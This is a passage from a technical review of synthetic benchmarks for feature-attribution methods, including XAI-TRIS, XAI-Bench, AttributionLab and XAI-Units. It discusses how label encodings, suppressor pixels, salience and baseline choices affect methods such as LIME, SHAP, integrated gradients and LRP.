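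| L2X | 30 / 70 | 75 / 25 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| LASSO | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 | 58 / 55 | 56 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

The first three methods choose how many inputs to select for each row, while the researchers set the number for the other five methods. They set it to five inputs on Syn4 and Syn5, although only three matter when X₁₁ is negative. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have a false-discovery rate of 20%, averaged over all rows.

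LIME's results show the effect of encoding most clearly. It found all the squared inputs but only 19% of the product inputs, about what random guessing would give. LASSO, a linear model that pushes weak weights to zero, found neither product input. Its 75% on Syn3 is consistent with finding the three inputs that push the label mainly in one direction and missing X₈, which enters as an absolute value.

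Some of the failures on the product rule have more to do with training than with attribution. The labels in Syn1 are so noisy that even the best possible classifier is right only about 63% of the time, which makes the rule hard to learn from 10,000 rows. In a single run with a million training rows, SHAP rose from 64% to 98% and L2X from 30% to 100%, while LIME reached only 24%.

LIME's problem is therefore probably its linear fit, since the slopes of a product average out over a wide neighbourhood. Its settings may also contribute, because Lemhadri and colleagues report that LIME improves greatly when it doesn't first bin the input values. The comparison with SHAP also isn't quite fair, because SHAP explained a set of decision trees and LIME explained a neural network.

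Products are also easy to overlook when other effects compete with them. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives a single ranking for the whole dataset. Its ranking was perfect on Syn1, but on Syn4 it scored 67 / 40, exactly the score that selecting the switch and the four squared inputs, but neither product input, would give. On Syn6, any fixed list of five inputs can score at most 60%, because the switch matters on every row and each other input matters on half of them. The forest scored 60%, while LIME and L2X scored lower even though they can choose different inputs for each row.

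### How a selector can hide the switch

The switch causes a different failure in INVASE and L2X. Suppose the selector leaves out the switch input, X₁₁, whenever it is positive, so the predictor receives a zero in its place. The predictor can learn that zero means "positive" and still apply the correct rule. INVASE also penalizes each selected input during training, so leaving out X₁₁ improves its training score. The prediction stays accurate, but the explanation omits an input that matters on every row.

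Ellinson and colleagues prove that this trick can hide a switch at least as often as the switch takes its most common setting, which is 50% of the time here. In their experiments, INVASE identified the switch on about 51% of rows and L2X on about 58%. Correcting this error alone would have raised INVASE's true-positive rate to at least 99.8% on all three switched datasets. The original median-rank score might not have revealed the fault at all.

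Hide&Seek replaces part of each unselected input with a random draw from the data, so the selector has no special value to use as a code. REAL-x trains its predictor separately, on randomly blanked rows, before training the selector. Both methods identified the switch on every row in the median run. LIME found it on only 18% of rows in one run. LIME has no selector that could use such a code, so a likelier cause is that changing X₁₁ doesn't affect the output unless the change crosses zero, which makes the switch another flat region.

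L2X performed best in 2018, RbX in 2022 and Hide&Seek in 2026, each in tests run by its own developers. Hide&Seek did not lead in every test. When its developers used the same formulas to generate labels from real credit-card records, whose columns are strongly correlated, INVASE recovered 100% of the inputs to the radial rule, while Hide&Seek recovered 67%.

### Three definitions of the right answer

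All the datasets so far define the right answer as the set of inputs that matter. They don't specify how much each input matters, so a method can pass even if the amounts it assigns are badly wrong.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, use exact Shapley values instead. Real data rarely contain enough rows to work out the network's expected output for every subset of inputs, but their library, XAI-Bench, generates inputs from known distributions, so it can calculate these expectations exactly. Its rules for the label are:

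- linear, with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on;
- piecewise linear, with the same weights in reverse order when the inputs don't add up to a positive number;
- piecewise constant, a sum of step functions;
- nonlinear additive, with absolute values, cosines and exponentials adapted from the L2X data.

None of these is a plain product, the encoding that gave LIME the most trouble.

The main score is the correlation between a method's attributions and the exact Shapley values. For a network trained on the additive rule, with a correlation of 0.5 between inputs, SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME 0.71. SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated inputs, scored 0.93. L2X scored −0.01, no better than random numbers. This score favors SHAPR, which is designed to estimate Shapley values, over L2X, which is designed only to select inputs. Another score measures how well the attributions predict the change in output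 when noise is added to the inputs. On that score, L2X had half of SHAP's error, although the results varied a lot between trials.

*AGOP-IxG* takes its right answer from the slope of the true rule. Each dataset has 20 inputs and three classes. Each class has a score s, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the linear dataset, each score is a weighted sum of the first five inputs. The other two use these formulas:

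- Sparse nonlinear: s₀ = sin(x₀) + x₁², s₁ = x₂x₃ + x₄, s₂ = cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
- Interaction: s₀ = x₀x₁ + x₂, s₁ = x₃x₄ + x₅, s₂ = x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

For these two, the paper estimates the slope by changing each input slightly in both directions (finite differences), then multiplies the slope by the input. This favours gradient times input, even over exact Shapley values for a network that has learned the true scores perfectly.

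For s₀ = x₀x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 1, 0.8), gradient times input gives 1, 1 and 0.8, so x₂ ranks last. Shapley values split the product equally between its two factors, giving ½, ½ and 0.8, so x₂ ranks first. The benchmark would mark the Shapley ranking as wrong. It also gives a feature zero attribution wherever the score is flat in that feature. In the first sparse score, for example, it counts zero as the correct attribution for x₀ at x₀ = π/2 because the sine's slope is zero there, even though the sine has risen from 0 to 1.

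The method under test, AGOP-IxG, is a filtered form of gradient times input. It finds the directions in which the network's output changes most across the training data and keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along them. The table shows the rank correlation with the correct attribution, followed by the share of attribution that went to irrelevant inputs. Both are averages over four random seeds, each with a new dataset and network.

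| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.629 |

Repeating the training is worthwhile because random starting weights can change the result. In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) trained the same feature-ranking network ten times on the same data and got slightly different rankings.

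LIME again does well on the linear rule but very poorly on products. On the linear data, it even beats AGOP-IxG on a third score, the share of top-ranked inputs that are correct (0.915 against 0.895).

Plain gradient times input came last on the linear data and second to last on the other two datasets, so the definition of the right answer clearly didn't decide the ranking by itself. A trained network's gradients are probably much noisier than the true rule's, and the AGOP filter removes some of that noise.

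*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) also defines the right answer by slopes. Its model produces a separate set of linear weights for each row, and training penalises weights that fail to predict the output at nearby points. At one test point, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90. The penalised model gave 0.66 and 0.91, while the original model, which lacks the penalty, gave values near zero, although both predicted almost equally well. The penalty pushes the weights towards the slopes, so the test largely checks whether the penalty worked as designed. Still, the original model's weights would mislead a user under any of the three definitions, because both inputs affect the output.

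The right answer in *AGOP-IxG* has another weakness, which affects every method. The label depends only on the differences between the three class scores, so an input with the same weight in all three can never change which score is highest, but the benchmark still credits it. A network could therefore classify perfectly without learning the scores used to define the right answer.

The networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training data, even though the labels contained noise. The paper concludes that the remaining test errors are unavoidable. A network can only fit randomly altered labels by memorising them, and it may use the irrelevant inputs to do so. Attributing importance to those inputs would then describe the network accurately, even though the rule doesn't use them. In that case, AGOP-IxG could be giving irrelevant inputs a low share of attribution partly because it filters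 out the network's actual use of them.

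## Images with linear, multiplicative, moving and XOR shapes (XAI-TRIS)

Most of the tabular datasets above use independent inputs, so no input can act as a suppressor by cancelling noise in another. But in images, neighbouring pixels tend to get lighter or darker together. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues plant shapes in images and vary both how the shapes encode the class and how strongly the background pixels are correlated. They released the benchmark in 2023 and published a journal version in 2024.

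The benchmark has 12 datasets, one for each combination of four encodings and three backgrounds. Each contains 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. The shapes are T and L tetrominoes, two of the four-block pieces in the game Tetris.

### Two equations and four encodings

Let a be an image with the value 1 on the shape and 0 everywhere else, and let η be the background. The additive equation is

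x = α · R(H(a)) + (1 − α) · G(η),

and the multiplicative equation, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel, is

x = (1 − α · R(H(a))) · G(η).

H slightly blurs the edges of the shape, R can move and rotate it, and G can smooth the background. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the shape. The encodings are:

- Linear: the additive equation puts a T near the top left in one class and an L near the bottom right in the other.
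- Multiplicative: the shapes and places are the same, but the multiplicative equation combines them with the background.
- Moving (RIGID in the paper): the additive equation puts a smaller T or L at a random place, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: every image has both shapes in their fixed places, and each shape either raises or lowers the pixel values. One class has two shapes of the same sign, and the other has two of opposite sign.

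A weighted sum of pixels can reveal the class only under the linear encoding. Under the multiplicative rule, the shape dims the noise, but the noise averages zero both before and after. A network must therefore detect that the noise is fainter, for example by squaring it. When the shape moves, no pixel reliably indicates one class. The XOR encoding uses the product rule again, with two shapes in place of two inputs. As expected, a linear model did no better than chance on the last three encodings.

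The first background is white noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a normal distribution. The second is the same kind of noise smoothed by a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The third consists of greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with each picture's average subtracted.

The correct answer is the set of pixels that the blurred shape covers. For the linear and multiplicative encodings, it includes both shape locations in every image, because an empty top left corner identifies the class as reliably as an L at the bottom right.

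### Faint shapes and glaring ones

The team trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with four fully connected layers, and a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. For each dataset, they tried 20 values of α and looked for one that gave an average accuracy of at least 80% over ten trained models. The table shows the chosen α and the lowest and highest average accuracy among the model types.

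| Encoding | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 (87.9–90.1%) | 0.02 (99.9–100%) | 0.1 (86.2–93.9%) |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 (85.8–100%) | 0.04 (89.2–98.5%) | 0.3 (91.2–91.3%) |
| Moving | 0.575 (88.9–100%) | 0.375 (99.5–100%) | 0.6 (92.0–99.9%) |
| XOR | 0.1 (99.9–100%) | 0.1 (100%) | 0.2 (99.9–100%) |

With these values, the linear shape is lost in the noise to a human eye, while the moving one stands out sharply. Before mixing, the additive procedure scales the shapes and the backgrounds so that their squared pixel values have the same total. A fixed shape covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels, or one sixteenth of the image, so at equal weights each of its pixels would be √16 = 4 times the standard deviation of the noise. The linear shape has α = 0.03, which reduces this to 4 · 0.03/0.97 ≈ 0.12. The moving shape covers only 64 pixels and has α = 0.575,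 which gives 8 · 0.575/0.425 ≈ 11. Both figures ignore the blurring.

Comparing encodings in XAI-TRIS therefore also means comparing faint shapes with obvious ones. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the moving shapes and advise caution in interpreting those results. They mention the alternative of using the same strength for all datasets, although some networks might then fail to learn the task.

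The paper prescribes the same scaling for the multiplicative equation, but the experiments can't have used it as printed, so the multiplicative values of α have to be read differently. Scaling over 40,000 images would turn each 1 in the pattern into about 1/3,200. At α = 0.64, that would dim the white noise on the shape by 0.02%, which no network could detect. If the pattern stayed at 1, the same α would dim the noise by 64%, which fits the CNN's accuracy of 100%.

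### The methods and their model-blind rivals

The benchmark compares sixteen attribution methods, including saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and versions of SHAP. It also includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working backward to the input. Two others, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, extend the activation pattern to networks with many layers. The activation pattern is the covariance score that was zero for the suppressor in the two-input example.

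Four baselines produce importance maps without using the network. Two apply edge-detection filters (Sobel and Laplace) to the image, one assigns random values, and one uses the image itself as the map. If an attribution method can't outperform these baselines, the benchmark provides no evidence that the method benefits from its access to the network.

The team scored maps only for test images that every suitable classifier had labelled correctly, and took absolute values first. They used three scores:

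- Precision among the k highest-scored pixels, where k is the number of pixels in the right answer.
- Earth mover's distance (EMD): how far importance would have to travel, by the cheapest route, to match the right answer. The score is 1 minus the average distance divided by the longest distance in the image.
- Importance mass accuracy (IMA): the share of total importance that lies on the right pixels.

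EMD leaves a narrow range between random and perfect scores, because random maps averaged about 0.7 on moving shapes and 0.875 on the others. The longest distance in the image is about 89 pixels, so a score of 0.875 still means moving importance by 11 pixels on average. A reader who didn't know the random score would think a method at 0.9 was excellent.

IMA is easier to read, and it allows for the fact that a network may need only part of a shape to recognise it. A map that highlights just that part can still score 1. But the score for a random map depends on the encoding. The two fixed shapes cover 12.5% of the image before blurring, while a moving shape covers 1.6%, so an IMA of 0.5 is much further above chance on a moving shape.

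### Where methods lost to an edge filter

In many settings, IMA was 0.5 or lower for every method, so at least half of the importance fell outside the planted shapes. Clark and colleagues list four exceptions with averages above 0.8, all for CNNs on moving shapes: LRP on white noise and on photographs, and integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP) on white noise.

The choice of method usually mattered less than the dataset and the network. Gradient-based methods scored similarly to one another, as did the versions of SHAP. LIME was the outlier, failing in every setting. This may be a problem of scale, because its linear model has to weight thousands of pixels and the team generally kept default settings. LIME failed even on the linear encoding, so its failures on these images don't confirm the specific weakness with products that it had on tabular data.

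PatternNet and PatternAttribution show a clearer effect of encoding. They did best on the linear data, as they had in the benchmark's forerunner, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022). They also did best on XOR, but were worse on moving shapes than on fixed ones. Both methods learn the complete pattern, with both the T and the L, from the training data. This suits XOR, where every image contains both shapes in the same places, but not moving shapes, which have no fixed pattern to learn.

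On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods for both moving and XOR shapes. The filter compares each pixel with its neighbours. Smoothed noise changes slowly, so the filter's output is close to zero over most of the background and larger around the edges of a shape. White noise changes abruptly everywhere, so the filter has no such advantage there. The strength of the shapes probably matters too. By the calculation above, an XOR shape on smoothed noise has a strength of about 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for a linear shape, and the filter did not do notably well on linear shapes.

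The edge filter won even though EMD puts outlines at a disadvantage. Clark and colleagues scored four idealised maps, and the one that marked only the shape's outline did worst. The win doesn't prove that attribution methods merely trace edges, since a method can lose to an edge filter because the network itself relies on pixels outside the shape.

Smoothing the noise lowered scores and widened their spread in most settings. The clearest drop was in IMA for moving shapes.

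### The same images, a different network

The three types of model gave similar scores on the linear data. The CNN did best on moving shapes, while the MLP did relatively better on the multiplicative and XOR data. A CNN applies the same filters across the whole image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears, whereas an MLP has separate weights for every pixel. Both could classify well and still produce very different maps.

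A user therefore can't tell from a poor map alone whether the attribution method or the network is at fault. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) had already shown this with the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals that is unrelated to the class.

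The gradients of both an MLP and a CNN highlighted both blocks after ordinary training, but only the digit after adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it. The images, the planted feature and the attribution method were the same, so the difference came from the training.

Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for the fault in the ordinary networks, where the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. Leakage could also contribute to low scores on moving shapes in XAI-TRIS, since those shapes can appear almost anywhere. With the linear and multiplicative encodings, highlighting the place where the other class has its shape counts as correct.

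### How smoothed noise creates suppressor pixels

A pixel just outside a fixed shape contains only background, so its value is statistically independent of the class. If the background is white noise, the pixel doesn't help the network either. If the noise is smoothed, the pixel's value is close to the background value under the shape, so a network can subtract it from a pixel inside the shape, as f = x₁ − x₂ removed the disturbance in the two-variable case.

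After the team's blur, two noise pixels r pixels apart have a correlation of e^(−r²/400), if we ignore the edges of the image. At six pixels, roughly the width of a shape's blurred edge, the correlation is 0.914. Subtracting one pixel from the other therefore leaves noise with 2 · (1 − 0.914), or about 17%, of a single pixel's noise variance. A network can remove more of the noise by combining many pixels.

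For the linear encoding with a signal strength of α = 0.02, the best possible classifier would label only about 82% of images correctly on white noise. On smoothed noise with the same α, all three types of model reached at least 99.9% accuracy. The shape was no stronger, so the models must have been cancelling the background.

With smoothed noise, Clark and colleagues also saw halos of importance just outside the shapes in many maps for the linear model and the MLP. The halos likely appeared because subtracting those pixels would help a network.

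But suppressors can't explain all the importance outside the shapes. In white noise, the pixels are independent, so a background pixel can't help remove noise from a shape pixel, and an ideal network would ignore it. Yet IMA was well below 1 for most methods. Either the methods were wrong or the trained networks responded to irrelevant pixels. The second explanation is plausible because the team trained the networks without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. XAI-TRIS can't tell which explanation is right because it doesn't measure which pixels each network uses.

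### Is credit for a suppressor a mistake?

The argument for counting importance on suppressor pixels as a false positive starts from how people use importance maps. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) require that any feature to which a method gives significant importance be statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property.

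Suppose a disease affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for the normal difference between younger and older patients. A doctor who sees "age" near the top of an importance list might wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease, and a researcher might design a study around that false link. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a similar example from epilepsy, where a model uses a signal from a healthy brain region to remove noise from the diseased region's signal. Highlighting both regions could suggest that both are diseased.

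The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, and the model uses age. Chen and colleagues call this being "true to the model". Sundararajan and colleagues include a version of it, called sensitivity, among their axioms for integrated gradients. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature must receive some credit. For f = x₁ − x₂, no attribution method can satisfy both sensitivity and the statistical association property, because changing x₂ alone changes the output, so sensitivity requires crediting the suppressor x₂, which the statistical association property forbids.

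Sensitivity can also be useful in practice. If dirt on a camera lens covers the pixels a network uses to measure background light, the network may misjudge a nearby object. An engineer looking for the fault needs to know that the network depends on those pixels, and a map that shows them as irrelevant would lead the engineer to look elsewhere.

Haufe and colleagues reply that such examples make it unclear what "using a feature" means. When a model cancels a disturbance completely, changing the disturbance in the world has no effect on the output. For example, a passing cloud darkens the shape and its surroundings together, and the subtraction removes the darkening. But editing only the surrounding pixels in the image file does change the output. Integrated gradients, ablation and the fixed-baseline Shapley value all measure the effect of edits like this.

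So the two sides can agree about how the network behaves and still disagree about which kind of change an importance score should describe. Editing one pixel at a time is the right test for an engineer who wants to know how the network could fail, but a poor one for a doctor or researcher who wants to learn about the disease, because treating the suppressor cannot affect the target.

It is therefore fair to call a highlighted region a false positive when a user reads the map as showing where the information about the class is. Many users read maps this way, and papers on the methods have sometimes encouraged it. Haufe and colleagues point to the paper that introduced LIME, which suggests that a doctor can judge a flu prediction by checking whether the highlighted symptoms make sense. Such a false positive does not show that the method has misdescribed the network, because testing that requires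 networks whose mechanism is fixed in advance.

Clark and colleagues suggest that future methods aim to mark each pixel as either informative or a suppressor. Such a map would serve both kinds of user, but producing it would require more than the network's weights, because the same weights can combine two independent pieces of evidence in one dataset and cancel noise in another.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

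If importance scores describe what a network has learned, they should change when the network learns something different. In *Feature salience*, from the same line of work, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added the same translucent watermark to some of the photographs, always in the same place.

They made three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each class had it, so it was no help in telling them apart. The third had no watermarks. They trained CNNs on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below are the percent chance that the network ranks a random cat and dog correctly, and guessing would score 50.

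| Training data | Tested with watermark as clue | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as clue | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network relied on the watermark, because its score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped being a clue. The second network's score hardly changed. An attribution method meant to catch such shortcuts should give the watermark much more importance in the first network than in the second.

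The team applied five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, which passes only positive signals backwards through the network. For each test image, with and without the watermark, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average importance over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the area is no more important than the image as a whole, according to the method.

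The values centred around 1 for images without a watermark and were much higher for images with one, whichever data the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in this measure (R² above 0.45), while whether the watermark had been linked to the class in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained on images without watermarks produced maps that highlighted the watermark, and the maps looked much like the output of a Laplace filter.

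This casts doubt on a well-known success of LRP. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars and found that it assigned high importance to a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class. They concluded that the classifier had learned a shortcut. That may well be true, but the new results suggest that LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not used it.

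Clark and colleagues conclude that importance depends mainly on salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the test image. The experiment supports this as an account of what distinguishes high scores from low ones, but it doesn't prove that the high scores are wrong about the networks. The networks trained without watermarks lost 2.7 points when half the test images had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks may have used the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to recover the fur or background underneath. In both cases, some importance on the watermark would be correct under model ground truth.

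A user who saw only the importance maps would struggle to tell the network with the shortcut from the two without it. But testing each network on images where the watermark was no longer a clue revealed the difference at once.

The result also depended on how brightness was coded, with the watermark receiving substantially less importance when small numbers stood for bright pixels and large numbers for dark ones. This is expected for methods that multiply a slope by the distance from a baseline of zero, because reversing the coding moves the baseline from black to white. For example, a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a slope of 1 gets 0.9 in credit. When the coding is reversed, its value becomes 0.1 and the slope of the same function becomes −1. The pixel then gets −0.1, which is one ninth of the original size, even though the picture and the prediction are unchanged.

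The team also changed the lightness of whole images in a second experiment, and the results again supported salience as the explanation. If that explanation is right, the encoding may have contributed less to the best results in XAI-TRIS than it seems. The averages above 0.8 all came from moving shapes, which by the earlier calculation were roughly 90 times as strong, relative to white noise, as the shapes in the linear data.

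## Networks built by hand to fix the encoding

Nobody knew which pixels the trained networks in XAI-TRIS used. *AttributionLab* and *XAI-Units* set their networks' weights by hand, so what those networks use is known. Both do this because, when a benchmark plants features only in the data, a network can get every label right without using every planted feature.

### A network that skipped the centre

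*AttributionLab* demonstrates this with a training set of just two images, one per class. One image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. A network trained on these images labelled both correctly. The team then split each image into two new ones, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network labelled 100% of the edge images correctly, but only 50% of the central ones, which is chance.

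An attribution method that gave the central objects a score of zero would be right about this network. But a benchmark based on data ground truth would count that score as an error, because the central objects indicate the class as reliably as the edge objects do.

The paper concludes that the network completely ignored the centre, which is slightly more than the test proves. Suppose a network gives the edge object a weight of 3 and the central object a weight of 1, and always adds 2 in favour of one class. It would label both edge images correctly and put both central images in the same class, so it would also score 100% and 50%. Yet removing the central object would still change its output. Two training images also can't show how often this happens with ordinary datasets.

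### Counting coloured pixels with known weights

*AttributionLab* fixes the encoding by designing the data and the weights together, one module at a time. In the main task, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. One module detects colours, a second counts the pixels of each colour, and a third passes the counts to a softmax, which turns them into probabilities.

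The colour detector consists entirely of ReLUs. For a whole number x, the formula

Aᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

gives 1 if x is above i and 0 otherwise. For example, A₄(7) = 3 − 2 = 1. The network can then check whether x equals N:

E_N(x) = ReLU(A_(N−1)(x) − A_N(x)).

A pixel has red, green and blue values, so three of these checks are enough to recognise a colour. The detector adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three values match. Every pixel of a target colour therefore adds 1 to that colour's count, and background pixels add nothing.

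The other task uses black images with white pixels scattered in four patches. The network counts the white pixels and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. With 100 white pixels, one layer subtracts multiples of 30 to get 100, 70, 40, 10 and 0. The next layer takes the differences between neighbours, which are 30, 30, 30 and 10. Later layers remove the 30s, leaving 10. This network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as ResNet-8, a small conventional image network.

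To imitate how trained networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, the team also gave the colour network extra channels that switch on for any colour other than the targets and the background. These channels have random connections to the counting module, so an unfamiliar colour disturbs the counts.

### Most failures came from the settings

In the colour task, the correct attribution is 1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for the background. The team used F1 to score each map against these values, and failed any method that scored below 0.5.

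Occlusion is ablation with a small window that slides across the image. DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. GradCAM builds a coarse map from a layer inside the network and enlarges it to the size of the image. IBA limits how much information can pass through a layer inside the network. ExPerturb searches for a small region that preserves the output.

| Method | Setting | Passed at 0.5? |
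|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Baseline is the true background | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Baseline is black | No |
| LIME | Segments from SAM or Quickshift | Yes |
| LIME | Segments from Felzenszwalb | No |
| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels scored alone | No |
| GradCAM, ExPerturb, IBA | Positive pixels only, with a blurred answer | Yes |

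The two baselines look almost identical, since the true background has the value 20 in all three colour channels and black has 0. Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so it must give every background pixel zero when the baseline is the true background, but with a black baseline the distance is 20. Black is also an unfamiliar colour, so turning a background pixel black activates the extra channels and changes the output. Integrated gradients describes this change correctly, but the benchmark counts the result as an error because it is designed to test a different change. Without the extra channels, the black baseline would not harm the background scores.

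DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, even when neighbouring pixels had the same colour. The paper treats this as a weakness of the method. But the team ran DeepSHAP only with the black baseline, so the random connections may have partly caused the errors.

LIME's results depended on how the image was cut into segments, because LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score. Only about half the pixels in each patch are coloured, and the rest show the background. Even if the segments matched the patches perfectly, precision would be 0.5 and recall at most 1, so F1 could not exceed 0.67. LIME with Quickshift segments passed the test at 0.5 but failed the stricter one at 0.6. LIME with SAM, a recent segmentation model, passed at 0.6, so it came close to the 0.67 limit.

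The benchmark's answer of −1 for all three losing colours is also debatable. If the four colours have 100, 90, 60 and 50 pixels, the softmax makes the slope for the third colour e³⁰ (about 10 trillion) times smaller than for the second. A method based on slopes would therefore be correct to show that, of these three, only the runner-up matters for a small change.

The black-and-white task raises fewer of these problems because its background really is black. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP had nearly perfect precision and recall. The team did not report results for plain gradients but tested guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backwards. This method found most of the white pixels but also credited black pixels inside the patches.

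Even here, whether a pixel counts as relevant depends on how relevance is defined. With 90 white pixels, the output is 0, the same as for an all-black image. Exact integrated gradients would therefore assign every white pixel an attribution of zero, although removing any one of them changes the output from 0 to 29.

### Checking the deletion test

Because the correct pixels are known, *AttributionLab* can also test the common substitute for ground truth, which is to delete or insert the top-scored pixels and measure how the output changes. The paper ranks eight methods with three such tests and compares each ranking with the ranking by F1. In the colour task, the rank correlation was 0.65 for a test that removes random groups of pixels, 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, so insertion gave almost no information about which methods were best.

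The paper attributes the low correlations to the extra channels, since these tests paint pixels black. In a network without the disturbance, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. The two sets of correlations are not fully comparable, because the first ranking by F1 uses only the pixels of the winning colour, while the second uses all the coloured pixels. An appendix also describes the second network as keeping its extra channels and changing only its counting weights. The low correlations are a good reason to distrust deletion tests, but their cause is less certain.

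### One behaviour per network

*XAI-Units* borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where programmers check one small function at a time. Each of its tabular units pairs a synthetic dataset with a handcrafted network that shows one behaviour:

- Weighted sum: the output is a linear function of the inputs.
- Conflict: a yes/no input cancels the effect of a continuous input.
- Interaction: a yes/no input changes the weight of a continuous input.
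- Pertinent negative: the output depends on an input being zero, such as a heart rate of zero.
- Shattered gradient: a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the slope.
- Uncertainty: some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the softmax.
- Boolean formula: the network computes a logical rule on inputs of 1 (true) and −1 (false).

In the Boolean networks, AND returns the smallest of its inputs and OR returns the largest, according to XAI-Units' *model* page. OR resembles the saturated sum because once one input is true, further true inputs don't change the output.

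For most units, the XAI-Units library calculates an expected attribution by setting inputs to zero. In an example from its *Quickstart* guide, a weighted sum has ten inputs. The first input is −1.13 and its weight is about −0.95, so its expected attribution is the product, 1.07. The ten attributions add up to the output.

The paper reports results for seven methods on 1,000 test rows, averaged over five trials. For each dataset, the team also trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 100 units. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions (lower is better), first for the handcrafted network and then for the trained one.

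| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Pertinent negative | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.045 |
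| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.072 |
| LIME, lasso fit | 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.092 / 0.113 | 0.090 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.230 | 0.058 / 0.076 |

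Every method handled the weighted sum well. Of the rest, the conflict unit is the most informative, because the methods' errors follow almost exactly from its wiring.

### A cancelled input, step by step

Take a continuous input x with a weight of 0.5 and a yes/no input c that cancels it. The output should be 0.5x when c is 0 and zero when c is 1. Two hidden units with a very large weight on c can do this:

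f(x, c) = ReLU(0.5x − 100c) − ReLU(−0.5x − 100c).

At x = 2 and c = 0, the hidden units are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the ReLUs receive −99 and −101, so both hidden units and the output are 0.

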